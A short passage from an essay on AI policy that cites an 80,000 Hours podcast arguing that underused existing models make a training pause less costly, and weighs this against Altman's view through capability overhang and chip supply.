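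80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) uses the same fact to argue for a slowdown. In this podcast script from December, the presenter Luisa Rodriguez says that people are nowhere near making the most of existing AI, and that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. If so, pausing more powerful models would mean giving up fewer benefits than it seems.

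Both versions and Altman's can all be right. During a pause on training, users and toolmakers would get more out of existing models, which would shrink the capability overhang. This would also take more chips, which would be available for training when the pause ended.
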